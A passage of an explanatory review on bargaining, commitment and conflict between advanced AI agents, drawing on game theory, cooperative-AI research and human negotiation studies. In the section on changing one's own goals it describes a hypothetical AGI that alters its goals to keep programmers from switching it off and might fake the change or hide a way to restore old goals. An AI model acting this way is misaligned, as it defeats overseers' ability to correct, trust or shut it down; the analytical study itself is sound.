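Each agent therefore has a reason to bind itself while it still knows little about the other agent or which demands are sensible. Both would benefit from taking longer to think, but either one may lose if it waits alone. Kokotajlo gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He points out how badly this could have gone if she had been able to make any threat binding.

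One objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo replied that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might bind itself by changing its own code. Reputation may also restrain such systems less than it restrains people, for example if one successful threat could be devastating. He wasn't certain that the problem was big, and his argument rests on hypothetical agents. Its weakest point is the assumption that advanced AI systems would respond to threats so readily, since a system with a settled policy of ignoring threats would be a much less attractive target.

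### Changing one's own goals

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, considered a more drastic form of commitment. They argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with very broad abilities, might change what it wants to improve its bargaining position.

They imagined an AGI that wants only to make paperclips and fears that its programmers will switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. If it changes its goals so that it really does care about them, they may leave it running, and it may then make more paperclips than if it hadn't changed, so the change is worthwhile even by its original goal. Similarly, an AGI that is dividing $100 with someone could make itself hate any deal that gave it less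 than $80. The other party would probably agree to give it $80, but two AGIs that had both made this change would get nothing.

Such a change makes sense only if the AGI depends on how others treat it and they can see at least part of what it wants. An AGI powerful enough to ignore everyone else would have no reason to make it. Convincing others that the change is real may be difficult, because the AGI would do even better if it could fake it. They might suspect it of hiding a mechanism to restore its old goals later.

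Some commitments also backfire. Suppose an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone and destroys a weak one, but only raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. If the AGI has made itself unable to lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true. The attacker can then infer from silence that the castle is weak, so the AGI loses the castle half the time. An AGI that everyone knows can lie would lose only what is in the fields. But when an AGI could easily bind itself to honesty and chooses not to, others may suspect it of dishonesty.

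Miller and his co-authors expected a smarter AGI to understand game theory better, so its goals would come to depend on its intelligence. They presented this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The same reasoning suggests that a smart enough agent could overcome the handicap its intelligence creates, since it would notice that its predictability was costing it money. Their evidence is a set of invented scenarios, though, and they admitted they were very uncertain about which changes an AGI would make to negotiate better.

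### When a smarter agent can protect itself

Commitment is itself a capability, so a more intelligent agent should be better at acquiring it. Schelling noted that rational people can give up some of their rationality, for example by cutting off communication or putting their assets out of reach. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Pirates have less reason to threaten people who can't pay, so the law may be less cruel to the victims than it looks.

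In the 80-20 example, B could bind itself to refuse anything below 50 and show A that it has done so before A sends the machine. A would then negotiate in person. B would get the same 50 points as a naturally stubborn agent, and could still be flexible in its other negotiations.

B doesn't have to refuse every time. If it accepts the demand for 80 points 60% of the time, the machine earns A an average of 48 points, which is less than the 50 A could get in person. If A sends the machine anyway, B still gets 12 points on average instead of nothing. B also has to decide which demands to resist. As Miller and colleagues pointed out, it is hard to say exactly how a demand for $80 out of $100 differs from a barista's refusal to sell a latte for less than $3.95. A policy that treated both as blackmail would prevent ordinary trade.

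These defences require time to prepare and a way to make the commitment believable. AI systems may have better ways to make commitments believable than people do. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), suggests they could use subagents that must follow instructions others can inspect. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes how an agent that isn't ready to commit can instead stop itself from learning about the other side's commitments, and show that it has done so. An extreme commitment then can't influence it, so the other side has less reason to make one. This is risky because the other side might do the same, although agents could also make their commitments depend on each other's.

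If A has already sent the machine when B finds out, B can only choose between 20 points and nothing, and more intelligence won't recover the other 30. Schelling stressed that a show of obstinacy has to come before the other side commits, and that it does no good to be out of town when the messenger arrives. Refusing can still benefit B if B expects to meet other opponents who will hear about it. In a single encounter that nobody else observes, B just loses 20 points by refusing.

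An agent might try to avoid committing second by refusing to predict its opponent until it has committed itself. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed this as a simple solution for a superintelligent AI. Four days later, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, but still thought the method might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from causing a disaster.

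B can also commit first and still lose if A never sees the commitment. A sends the machine because it expects B to give in, B refuses, as it committed to, and neither gets anything. B would have been 20 points better off without the commitment. This could easily happen if A is a crude system that demands 80 from everyone and can't read B's code. An opponent as capable as B would have understood the commitment and negotiated, so B may do worse against a less intelligent opponent.

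## Why highly capable agents could still fail to agree

War is a very destructive form of bargaining breakdown, which makes it hard to explain if both sides are rational. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, points out that the two sides could agree beforehand to whatever terms a war would produce and avoid the losses from fighting.

His example has two states dividing $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each on average. Any division that gives each state at least $31 is better for both. Opposed interests and an expected gain from fighting therefore aren't enough to explain a war. Something must also stop the states from finding one of these deals.

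Overconfidence could prevent agreement. If each state is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. But Fearon argued, following the economist John Harsanyi, that two rational states with the same evidence should agree about who is likely to win. If they disagree, at least one must know something that the other doesn't. Telling the other wouldn't settle the disagreement, because a state gets a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so its rival has no reason to believe it.

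Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, built on Fearon's work to ask whether advanced AI systems would fight. They attributed wasteful conflict between rational agents to private information, an inability to make binding promises, or miscoordination, in which each party makes a demand that is reasonable given its own beliefs but the demands are incompatible. They argued informally that these are the only causes, apart from a few implausible cases.

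### What greater capability can remove

A capable AI system may be able to prove things that a human leader can only assert, for example by letting a rival inspect a copy of it. If full disclosure would expose a weakness, each side could send a copy to inspect the other and report back only what the deal requires. In the used-car case, a seller who could prove that her car was worth £8,000 to her could sell it for anything up to £12,000, and the market would no longer collapse.

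Binding promises matter most when the balance of power is about to change. Suppose the first state in Fearon's example has an even chance of winning a war today but only a 10% chance next year. War will then be worth minus $10 to it, so its rival could demand and get the whole $100. Fighting now is worth $30 to the first state. The rival would promise it $40 permanently to avoid war, but would have a reason to take the money back a year later. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggest that two AI systems could solve this problem by building a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

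Some disputes seem to be over a prize that can't be divided, such as which prince should take a throne. The parties could draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did for construction contracts. But if two states drew lots for a prize worth $100, and the loser could still get $30 on average by fighting, it would do better to fight than to concede and get nothing. Powell (2006) concluded that indivisible prizes are another case of the commitment problem, so binding promises would help here too.

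Formal results support this optimism up to a point. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* studies mechanisms such as contracts under which players pay each other depending on what they do. It proves that if every player strictly prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, such mechanisms can make that outcome an equilibrium too. The players still might not choose it, because there may be several outcomes that everyone prefers to the original one, and they may disagree about which is best.

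The abilities agents need to reach agreement might also arrive too late. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni point out that AI systems might be able to start a destructive war before they can prove their intentions, or might fear falling behind if they stopped to make themselves easier to inspect. Some systems may be so complex that others can learn how willing they are to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of them. A partial improvement could even make things worse, because an agent that can commit itself more firmly to a course of action may make more threats.

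Capability can also create these problems when only one side has it. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that people would struggle to measure an AI system's strength, and that sudden jumps in its abilities would shift the balance of power. People would then have to bargain with a party that might soon be able to break any agreement.

Sufficiently capable agents could plausibly overcome the problems of private information and weak promises. They have no similar way to overcome miscoordination, because an agent that is perfectly honest and perfectly able to bind itself can still commit to the wrong demand.

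### Two reasonable deals

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges uses the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as an example. Both governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to fighting one. He argues that a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding it, because the ability to solve certain problems is "largely orthogonal" to bargaining skill, whether that skill counts as part of intelligence or of rationality.

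One of these problems appears in the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together, but each must choose one without knowing the other's choice. The version below comes from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021).

| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Bach | 4 to A, 1 to B | Nothing for either |
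| A chooses Stravinsky | Nothing for either | 2 to A, 2 to B |

Maximising the total gain means going to Bach together, while maximising the gain of whoever is worse off means going to Stravinsky together. If A and B can both see the same coin toss, they could let it decide, which gives A 3 points and B 1.5 on average. Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the gains, favours the toss because its product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. All three rules treat A and B impartially, and a more intelligent player would only work out each rule's result faster.

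Lopsided payoffs cause the difficulty. If each person got 3 points from their favourite concert and 2 from the other, every impartial rule would recommend the coin toss. Even in lopsided games, impartial rules can exclude some deals. If one concert gave A 15 points and B 10, and the other gave A 1 and B 11, no impartial rule would pick the second. So reasonable agents can narrow down the options but may still be left with more than one.

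Torges worries that separately developed AI systems will use different rules. People seem to differ in this way. He cites ultimatum game experiments in which Western students' average offers were typically 42–48% of the money, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Some evidence suggests that people cooperate less with members of other cultures, but Torges considers it weak because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

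An agent could avoid all such clashes by accepting any efficient deal the other side proposes. But others would then offer it the efficient deal that was worst for it, much as A's machine demanded 80 of the 100 points.

### When both sides expect the other to give way

Torges calls the other difficulty the prior selection problem. A prior is what an agent believes before it sees the evidence, and rationality may not determine which prior it should have. Two agents with different priors could both reason perfectly, and one could still make a threat it considers credible while the other takes it for a bluff.

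Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points. Each must demand either 40 or 60 without seeing the other's demand. Each gets what they demanded if the two demands total 100 or less, and nothing otherwise.

Demanding 40 is safe because it is compatible with anything the other side can demand. Demanding 60 works only if the other side demands 40. If A thinks B will demand 40 with probability p, demanding 60 is worth 60p to A on average, which is more than 40 when p is above two thirds. If A and B each think the other will demand 40 with probability 0.7, demanding 60 is worth an expected 42 points to each, so both demand 60 and the deal fails.

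Neither agent has miscalculated or has hidden information about what the points are worth, and both hold the same belief. Each would have demanded 40 if it had known what the other was about to do.

Learning what the other agent believes doesn't settle how much to demand. If A finds out that B's estimate is 0.7, A can infer that B will demand 60, so A should demand 40. But if B has made the same discovery about A, B will also switch to 40. Each agent, if it foresees the other's switch, should go back to 60, and each further step of reasoning reverses the answer again.

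Torges argues that if the two sides first try to agree on a method for choosing between deals, they face another bargaining problem, because any method favours one side over the other. Agreeing on a way to choose the method raises the same difficulty, and he describes the result as "incompatibility problems all the way down".

More foresight could even make the dispute harder to resolve. Torges quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who argued that negotiators who know which deals are efficient will immediately start manoeuvring for the one they prefer. Those who don't know have more reason to explore the options together, and are less likely to reach a stalemate, though they may settle on an inefficient deal.

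Torges's regress shows that no level of discussion guarantees agreement, but disputes may still get easier to resolve at higher levels. In the earlier example of the firms' new distribution system, Nash's solution gives A 100 points and B 76, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each about 81. Accepting Nash's method would leave B only about 5 points worse off than under Kalai-Smorodinsky, while walking out would forfeit all 76 points, so B would have little reason to let the deal fail over the choice of method.

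### Agents trained apart

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when AI agents learn to cooperate separately and then meet. One game was a repeated version of the lopsided concert game. In another, two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. Their combined reward was highest when they always took coins that required them to move together, but this benefited one agent more. A fairer arrangement let the other agent sometimes take a coin of its own.

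Each agent learned one strategy for cooperating and another for punishing opponents that cheated. Some agents cooperated to maximise the total payoff, while others also gave weight to equality. Agents trained by such methods usually still cooperated with strangers in the prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game, where there was only one obvious way to cooperate. In the lopsided games, they did somewhat worse with strangers that had the same standard of fairness and much worse with strangers that had a different one. In the coin game, agents sometimes mistook a different standard for cheating and punished it.

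The researchers then built "norm-adaptive" agents, which accept more than one standard. If one notices its opponent following another acceptable standard, it picks again at random from its own list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards on that list. The table gives scores from the lopsided coin game, where 1 is the best possible result by one of the two standards and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate.

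| First player accepts | Second player accepts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Highest total | 0.82 |
| Highest total | Equality | 0.12 |
| Equality | Highest total | 0.92 |
| Highest total | Either | 0.69 |
| Either | Equality | 0.91 |
| Either | Either | 0.91 |

The agents clashed in only one of the two mixed pairings, probably because in the other each agent's standard favored its opponent. In the pairing that clashed, making just one agent flexible recovered most of the loss.

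However, an agent flexible enough to accept either standard will end up following its opponent's standard if the opponent accepts only one. Stastny and colleagues also proved that, beyond a certain point, an agent can do better against opponents with other standards only by becoming open to exploitation.

These agents were small neural networks that knew each other's payoffs exactly and could not discuss them. The experiments therefore show that miscoordination can occur without private information, but they provide little evidence about how often it would occur between capable agents that can talk. They also cast some doubt on Torges's claim that the ability to solve such problems is largely unrelated to bargaining skill. Distinguishing a different standard of fairness from cheating looks very much like a bargaining skill, and a simple version of it prevented most of the damage.

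### Reading the other side's program

In *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), DiGiovanni considers agents that can prove everything relevant about themselves and make any commitment believable. Each agent commits to a program, a set of rules for what to demand, which can depend on the other agent's program. In an example from *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a program demands everything if it can prove that the other program would give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half.

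If B reads A's program before choosing its own, B can always make a compatible demand. But A may have written a rule that demands 60 points if B looks first and 40 if it doesn't, because an agent that looks first probably intends to adapt to what it finds. Under this rule, B gets 40 points by looking. If B thinks A is more than two-thirds likely to demand 40 when B doesn't look, B does better to commit to 60 without looking. If A reasons the same way, both demand 60 and they fail to agree. Even if A can't write such a rule, it can wait until it sees B look and then commit to demanding 60.

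B could instead choose its program without looking, but have it demand 60 at first and fall back to 40 if the demands clash. A's program can then demand 60 from any program that is built to fall back. B may again prefer to take its chances with a fixed demand. (Some ways of renegotiating avoid this weakness, including certain safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were.)

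A compromise between two ideas of fairness runs into similar trouble. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points and each thinks it should get 60. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that A should accept less than 60, but only in deals that also give B slightly less than the 40 that A considers fair, and that B should do the same. If each gives up four points for every point it takes away from the other, they meet at about 33 points each. A third of the surplus is lost, but both do better than in a clash. B also can't get more than 40 points from A by exaggerating what it considers fair.

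DiGiovanni discusses this proposal in an earlier post, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He agrees that it works if both sides adopt it, but one side may not want to. Suppose A is very confident that B would back down without it. If A joins the scheme, B no longer has to fear a serious conflict and may demand more, so A stays out. B could promise not to raise its demand, but A would have to verify what B would have demanded if A had stayed out. DiGiovanni suspects that A's confidence would be misplaced, but says nothing guarantees that A will see this.

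### Learning to predict each other

Someone who expects capable agents to avoid these failures can object that the beliefs in the 40-60 example are bad. If every agent put the probability at 0.7, every agent would demand 60, and they would all soon learn from experience that they were wrong. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that, more generally, players who repeatedly face the same opponents and update their beliefs correctly eventually predict each other well and come close to an equilibrium. The result assumes that the players' initial beliefs did not rule out anything that could actually happen.

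Learning would help a lot in the 40-60 game. Suppose many agents play it with one another and have no basis for deciding who should get the larger share. If they learn to predict how often others demand 40, the rate settles at two thirds, where both demands do equally well. Both agents in a pair then demand 60 one time in nine, so breakdowns fall from 100% to about 11%. If the agents instead learn a custom, such as giving 60 to whoever arrived first, breakdowns disappear.

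DiGiovanni replies that the most dangerous bargain may be unlike any earlier one. A might know how B behaved in many smaller disputes, but B's beliefs have changed since then and the stakes are higher, so it is unclear how A should extrapolate from that record. This limits the Kalai and Lehrer result, which concerns long-run play and guarantees nothing about the first encounter. The reply is weaker for AI systems that bargain millions of times a day over ordinary matters, unless the rare bargain that matters most is very different from the rest.

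### Reasoning alike

Two exact copies that know they are copies will make the same demand, so both should demand 40, or 50 if the rules allow it. The same reasoning may work for agents that are much less similar. Suppose A thinks there is some chance that B's choice will match its own, and that B will otherwise demand 40 with probability 0.7. Demanding 40 is then better for A if the chance of a match is above about 5%. If that probability were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the chance of a match would have to be above 26%.

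This calculation works only if A treats its own choice as evidence about B's, which only some theories of rational choice recommend. DiGiovanni adds that two agents can accept the same theory and still differ in how they model the situation, which evidence they notice and what shortcuts they take. The best way to bargain also depends on which opponents an agent expects to meet, so agents that developed among different opponents may have learned different methods. He expects rational agents to fall into several clusters, with each agent able to predict others accurately from their similarity to itself only within its own cluster.

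He also quotes the economist David Pearce, who objected in 1984 to the idea that a player can work out an opponent's choice by imagining being in the opponent's place. The idea assumes that only one choice is rational. In the 40-60 game, either demand can be rational, depending on the player's beliefs, and in the concert game, A and B are in different positions.

### Merging and reasoned agreement

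AI systems might avoid bargaining with each other by becoming one system. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared them to two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of this, but the merged company has to make sure its managers and staff serve its interests. Two AI systems might find merging more attractive than companies do, because they could build a third system to pursue a combination of their goals. Dai later wrote in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AI systems would probably find it much easier than people do to coordinate, for example by merging.

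The merged system needs a weight for each original goal. In the example of the two sales territories, the firms could disagree widely about these weights and still get the same result. If A's points get any weight between 20% and 80%, and B's get the rest, the merged system gives A the north and B the south, which is worth 80 points to each firm.

The choice of weights matters much more when A and B are dividing 100 points that both value equally. If A's points get a weight of 51%, the merged system gives A all 100. A and B could choose the weights by lottery, but they would then have to bargain over the odds. Merging solves the problem of keeping an agreement, and sometimes the problem of reaching one. Some systems may also be unable to merge: Dai noted that an AI designed to let people shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't.

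Agents could also discuss which principles a fair agreement should satisfy, and settle on some that both can accept. Torges thinks many advanced systems might reason this way by default. But he is unsure whether their development will have favoured such reasoning, since training or an early commitment could fix a system's view of fairness before any discussion begins. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate together about these principles.

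Agents could also prepare for the discussion to fail. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni describe commitments with several levels, in which parties whose demands clash at one level try again at the next. If each level had an independent 20% chance of failing, three levels would reduce the chance of conflict to 0.8%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because an agent that is stubborn at one level is likely to be stubborn at the next, and knowing there is another level may encourage it to demand more at the first.

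### How likely failure is

The 40-60 example shows that being rational isn't enough for agents to reach agreement. The limits of learning and similarity suggest that greater intelligence wouldn't always prevent this failure either, at least when agents that developed separately first meet.

These arguments do not show that failure is likely. DiGiovanni thinks miscoordination is not inevitable, and he expects smart agents to "likely avoid catastrophic conflict overall". Any estimate of the risk depends on what agents will actually believe about each other, which these arguments cannot establish.

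How often agents clash also depends on how much they would lose. Suppose A and B each estimate the chance that the other will demand 40, each estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and a clash leaves both with nothing. Each side then demands 60 one time in three, and they clash one time in nine. Now suppose each side loses 200 points in a clash. Demanding 60 is then worthwhile only for an agent that is more than 92% sure the other will demand 40, and the chance of a clash falls to about 0.6%. Agents that understand how bad a conflict would be therefore have a strong reason to avoid the demands that lead to it.

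This protection depends on what the agents want. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni warn that training could produce spiteful agents, for example by rewarding agents for outperforming their opponents. Suppose a clash again leaves both sides with nothing, but each side counts every point the other gets as half a point lost. Demanding 60 is then worthwhile at any estimate above one third, and the chance of a clash rises from 11% to 44%, even though neither agent is less intelligent.

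## Stable skill in human negotiators and its link to mental ability

Some people get better deals in negotiations than others, but the difference may be due only to luck or easy opponents. If people who did well last week were no more likely than anyone else to do well this week, they would have no lasting skill for intelligence to explain.

### Do the same people keep doing well?

For decades, most researchers thought that lasting differences between negotiators hardly mattered. *Negotiation* (2000), a survey of the field in the *Annual Review of Psychology*, noted that hundreds of investigations of personality and background had explained little of how negotiators behave. Many findings contradicted one another. Barry and Friedman's *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* (1998) cites an earlier count in which nine of 16 experiments on authoritarian personalities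 found an effect on bargaining and seven did not. One study found that manipulative people negotiate better deals, and another found the opposite.

In most of this work, researchers chose a trait and checked whether it predicted results, so they could miss a real skill by choosing the wrong traits. A more direct test is to have each person negotiate with several opponents and see whether the same people keep doing well.

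Hillary Anger Elfenbein, a professor of organisational behaviour, and her colleagues published a test of this kind in 2008. The Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* describes how they divided nearly 150 MBA students into groups of four or five. Each student negotiated once with everyone else in their group, in a different exercise each time, such as a merger or a car purchase. The researchers scored how much value each student created and claimed. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variation in scores.

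For example, suppose the members of a group earn 50 points on average, and A earns 75 against B. A may be a good negotiator, B may be an easy opponent, the two may be an unusual match, or A may have been lucky. One meeting can't separate these explanations, but a full round of meetings can separate the first two from the rest. If A averages 60 points against everyone, A's own effect is 10 points. If people average 8 points more than usual when they face B, B's effect is 8 points. A should then earn about 68 points against B (50 + 10 + 8), and the other 7 points come from the match between them and from luck.

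A figure of 46% is high for results that also depend on opponents and chance, but skill may not account for all of it. A student who cared more than the others about winning would also have done consistently well, and the exercise could not separate motivation from ability. The students' traits affected both their own behavior and how their opponents reacted to them.

When each pair of negotiators meets only once, researchers still can't separate the effect of an unusual match from luck. Having A and B negotiate again wouldn't solve this, because they would remember the first negotiation. In *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018) instead used twins as stand-ins for each other. They recruited 124 pairs at an annual twins festival in Twinsburg, Ohio, according to Washington University in St.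 Louis' *Twin peeks*. While A haggled with B over fictional furniture in one tent, A's twin haggled with B's twin in another. Participants could win $1 to $20 depending on how they did, and 5% of the negotiations ended without a deal.

If A gets 7 points more than expected from B, and A's twin also gets 7 points more than expected from B's twin, the match between A and B is a better explanation than luck. Twins performed alike, as the researchers had expected. But the match between two particular negotiators explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. Individual differences explained more than twice as much of the variation in how people felt about the negotiation as the match did. Elfenbein suggested there may be "no one best negotiator" and that the right person to send may depend on the opponent.

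This seems hard to reconcile with the 46% from the MBA study. The results may differ because the twins only divided a fixed sum, while the students could also create value, and lasting skill may have more to do with creating value than with claiming it. This is only a guess, since the studies also differed in other ways, including who took part. Even twins are imperfect stand-ins for each other, which would probably make the effect of the match look smaller than it is.

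The stakes in both studies were low and the bargains were invented. In *Driving a Bargain*, Sosyura, Hankins and Liu measured skill from people's real car purchases. They used about 9 million sales in Texas between 2014 and 2023, and compared each buyer's price with what others paid for the same kind of car at the same dealership in the same month. They left out sellers that don't haggle, such as Tesla. Buyers who got a good price on one car tended to get a good price on the next. Managers who did well on cars also tended to earn higher returns on their houses.

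The 1,303 managers ran more than 700 Texas hospitals. Hospital managers usually negotiate how much an insurer will pay for each procedure, and what one insurer pays for a standard service varies by 30–45% between hospitals. A manager who was one standard deviation better at buying cars obtained payments about 10% higher for the same procedures. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average buyer and one who does better than five out of six others. Hospitals that already had healthier finances didn't attract better negotiators. When a skilled negotiator died, fell ill or retired, the hospital got worse prices over the next two to four years.

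Car prices reflect more than skill, since some buyers are too rich to care about the price and others hate haggling. Sosyura and colleagues found that family background and similar factors explained 26% of the differences between people, which could reflect attitudes to money as easily as technique. Still, whatever the car prices measured lasted over time and carried over to a very different kind of bargain with much higher stakes.

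### Intelligence and the price of a single good

Intelligence doesn't seem to explain why some managers negotiated better than others. Sosyura and colleagues found no significant link between managers' negotiation skill and an average score on the SAT, an American college admissions test, and the estimate was slightly negative. But an average SAT score is only a rough measure of a manager's intelligence, and hospital managers probably vary less in intelligence than the general population.

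Smithey Fulmer and Barry had expected intelligence to help, most of all in complicated negotiations. They reasoned that intelligent negotiators should be quicker to learn what the other side wants, better at judging offers, and less likely to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

Barry and Friedman had already tested part of this in two experiments. They measured general intelligence by students' scores on the GMAT, a business school admission test.

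In the first experiment, 184 pairs of students negotiated the price of an industrial good. Sellers had instructions to accept no less than $10 a unit, and buyers had instructions to pay no more than $35. Any price in between was acceptable to both, so each pair had a fixed $25 a unit to divide. Four pairs failed to agree.

Intelligence made almost no difference to how much negotiators gained. The correlation between test score and gain was 0.09 for buyers and 0.02 for sellers. Buyers who scored one standard deviation higher, or about 55 points, gained only about 50 cents more per unit on average. With some 160 test scores in each role, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.24 for buyers and 0.17 for sellers, but the data don't fit a strong one.

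Students' target prices mattered much more. The price a student remembered aiming for correlated with their gain at 0.57 for buyers and 0.60 for sellers. Students reported these targets after the negotiation, so some may have adjusted their memories to fit the result. Outgoing buyers also tended to do worse than other buyers, apparently because the seller's opening offer influenced their own first offer more. The average price was about $18 in the 21 pairs where an outgoing seller faced a reserved buyer, and about $23 in the 13 pairs where a reserved seller faced an outgoing buyer.

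Intelligence was of little use in this task, because both students got their limits from the instructions and had only one issue to negotiate. Barry and Friedman thought the result would apply best to bargains that depend on nerve and tactics, such as buying a used car, and to the last stage of a complex negotiation, when the analysis is over.

### Intelligence and finding a better deal

In the second experiment, one student represented the developer of a new shopping mall, and the other represented a large store that would rent space there. They had to write a contract clause on how freely the store could use its space or sublet it. They had no list of options or points, so they had to think of possible terms and judge what each was worth. Of the 49 pairs, 43 reached an agreement. Two doctoral students then ranked the agreements by their value to each side and by how well they met both sides'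 interests.

The table gives the correlations with intelligence from both experiments.

| Whose intelligence | Result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Buyer's gain on the price | 0.09 |
| Seller | Seller's gain on the price | 0.02 |
| Developer and store together | Total value of the clause to both | 0.40 |
| Developer and store together | How well the clause met both sides' interests | 0.50 |
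| Developer | Value to the developer | −0.26 |
| Developer | Value to the store | 0.50 |
| Store | Value to the store | 0.07 |
| Store | Value to the developer | 0.14 |

More intelligent pairs reached agreements with more total value, and even one intelligent negotiator helped. On a scale where the average total value was 8, pairs in which both students scored above the middle for intelligence reached 8.9, mixed pairs reached 8.0, and pairs in which both scored below the middle reached 7.5.

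However, the more intelligent negotiators didn't get the benefit themselves. A more intelligent developer helped the store and may have done slightly worse for the mall, although that correlation could easily be due to chance. Barry and Friedman suggested that such negotiators understood what the other side needed and provided it while giving up little, but couldn't use this understanding to gain more for themselves.

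This fits bargaining theory, since thinking of new options is a kind of problem-solving and dividing a known sum is not. But the experiment was small. Only 38 of the pairs that reached agreement had test scores for both members, so the true correlation between intelligence and total value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. The experiment also used only one exercise, in which only the store clearly gained from the other side's intelligence. A different exercise might have favoured someone else.

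Neither experiment investigated whether intelligence helps people reach agreement at all. Four negotiations failed in one experiment and six in the other, which was too few to find out. Barry and Friedman noted that some people may reach more agreements but on worse terms, while others get better terms but agree less often.

Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, combined the results of many negotiation studies. They concluded that the old consensus was wrong and had rested on an early review of limited data. Intelligence, emotional intelligence and many personality traits all predicted some results, including each person's own gains, the joint gains and how both sides felt afterwards. Elfenbein's later review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, *Individual Differences in Negotiation* (2015), reports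 more specifically that intelligence and creativity consistently help people find deals that benefit both sides.

Bargaining results in people are therefore statistically related to intelligence, at least where there is value to create, though the link isn't necessarily strong. In another article, *Individual differences in negotiation*, Elfenbein (2021) still described the results of research on individual differences as relatively weak.

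### When intelligence made no difference

Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017), in *Sense and sensibility*, found no link to mental ability even in a negotiation where both sides could gain. They had 65 pairs of people in Switzerland, mostly students, negotiate a job contract as recruiter and employee. The contract covered eight issues, including salary and holidays. On two issues, one side's gain was the other's loss. On another two, both sides wanted the same thing without knowing it, and on the remaining four they could gain by trading. Each person saw only their own points and received money for them. Pairs earned an average of about 9,450 points in total, out of a possible 13,200.

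Scores on a 20-minute reasoning test were almost uncorrelated with the pair's total points (−0.01) and with a person's own points (0.02). Schlegel and colleagues counted four earlier studies of intelligence in negotiation, all of which had found a small positive link with joint gains.

They suggested several reasons for the difference. Their participants chose from five fixed options on each issue, whereas Barry and Friedman's students had to invent the terms. Participants also negotiated only once, so intelligent ones could not learn from experience. The GMAT also tests skills beyond basic reasoning, such as reading tables and writing analysis, and some of these may help in a negotiation.

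The study may also have been too small. If the true correlation between intelligence and joint gains were 0.2, a sample of about 65 pairs would often show no clear link. The result is therefore evidence against a strong connection in this type of negotiation, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

### Reading the other person

Schlegel and colleagues also tested how well people recognise emotions. Participants watched 83 short video clips of actors expressing 14 emotions, such as relief, interest or irritation, and chose the word that best described each one. A recruiter who was one standard deviation better than average at this added roughly 500 points to the pair's joint total. The employee's ability made no difference to the total, perhaps because recruiters usually lead this kind of conversation.

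A negotiator who notices that the other person is relieved about the start date but tense about the salary learns something about that person's priorities. Negotiators need this kind of information to find a good trade when neither side can see the other's points. General intelligence doesn't guarantee that they will pick up on these cues. In this study, scores on the reasoning and emotion tests correlated at only 0.36.

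As with Barry and Friedman's intelligent developers, though, the other side benefited. Employees who faced a perceptive recruiter earned more, but the recruiters themselves did not. People who recognised emotions well also seemed more cooperative and likeable, so they may have used what they noticed to help rather than to bargain harder.

People with different aims might use the ability to recognise emotions differently. Elfenbein, Foo and White, in *Reading your Counterpart* (2007), found that people who recognised emotions well reached better joint deals and perhaps got slightly more for themselves too. Schlegel and colleagues pointed out that the negotiation exercise in that study was part of a management class, where business students may have been keener to win. The instructions in Schlegel and colleagues' own study presented negotiation as important to everyday life, which may have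 encouraged people to get along.

Schlegel and colleagues ran many separate tests on a small sample, so a few of the links they found between emotional abilities and bargaining could have arisen by chance. Their participants also took a second test, of knowledge about how emotions arise and change. When the researchers considered the strongest predictors together, this knowledge still predicted joint gains, but the ability to recognise emotions in the clips no longer did.

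A similar pattern appears when negotiators come from different cultures. Imai and Gelfand (2010) measured the cultural intelligence of 124 American and East Asian negotiators, which is the ability to deal effectively with people from other cultures, a week before they negotiated. Those who scored higher shared more of the information that helps both sides find good trades, and this led to higher joint profits. The link remained when they controlled for general intelligence, emotional intelligence, personality and experience abroad. So general intelligence doesn't fully explain negotiators' skill, even at creating value.

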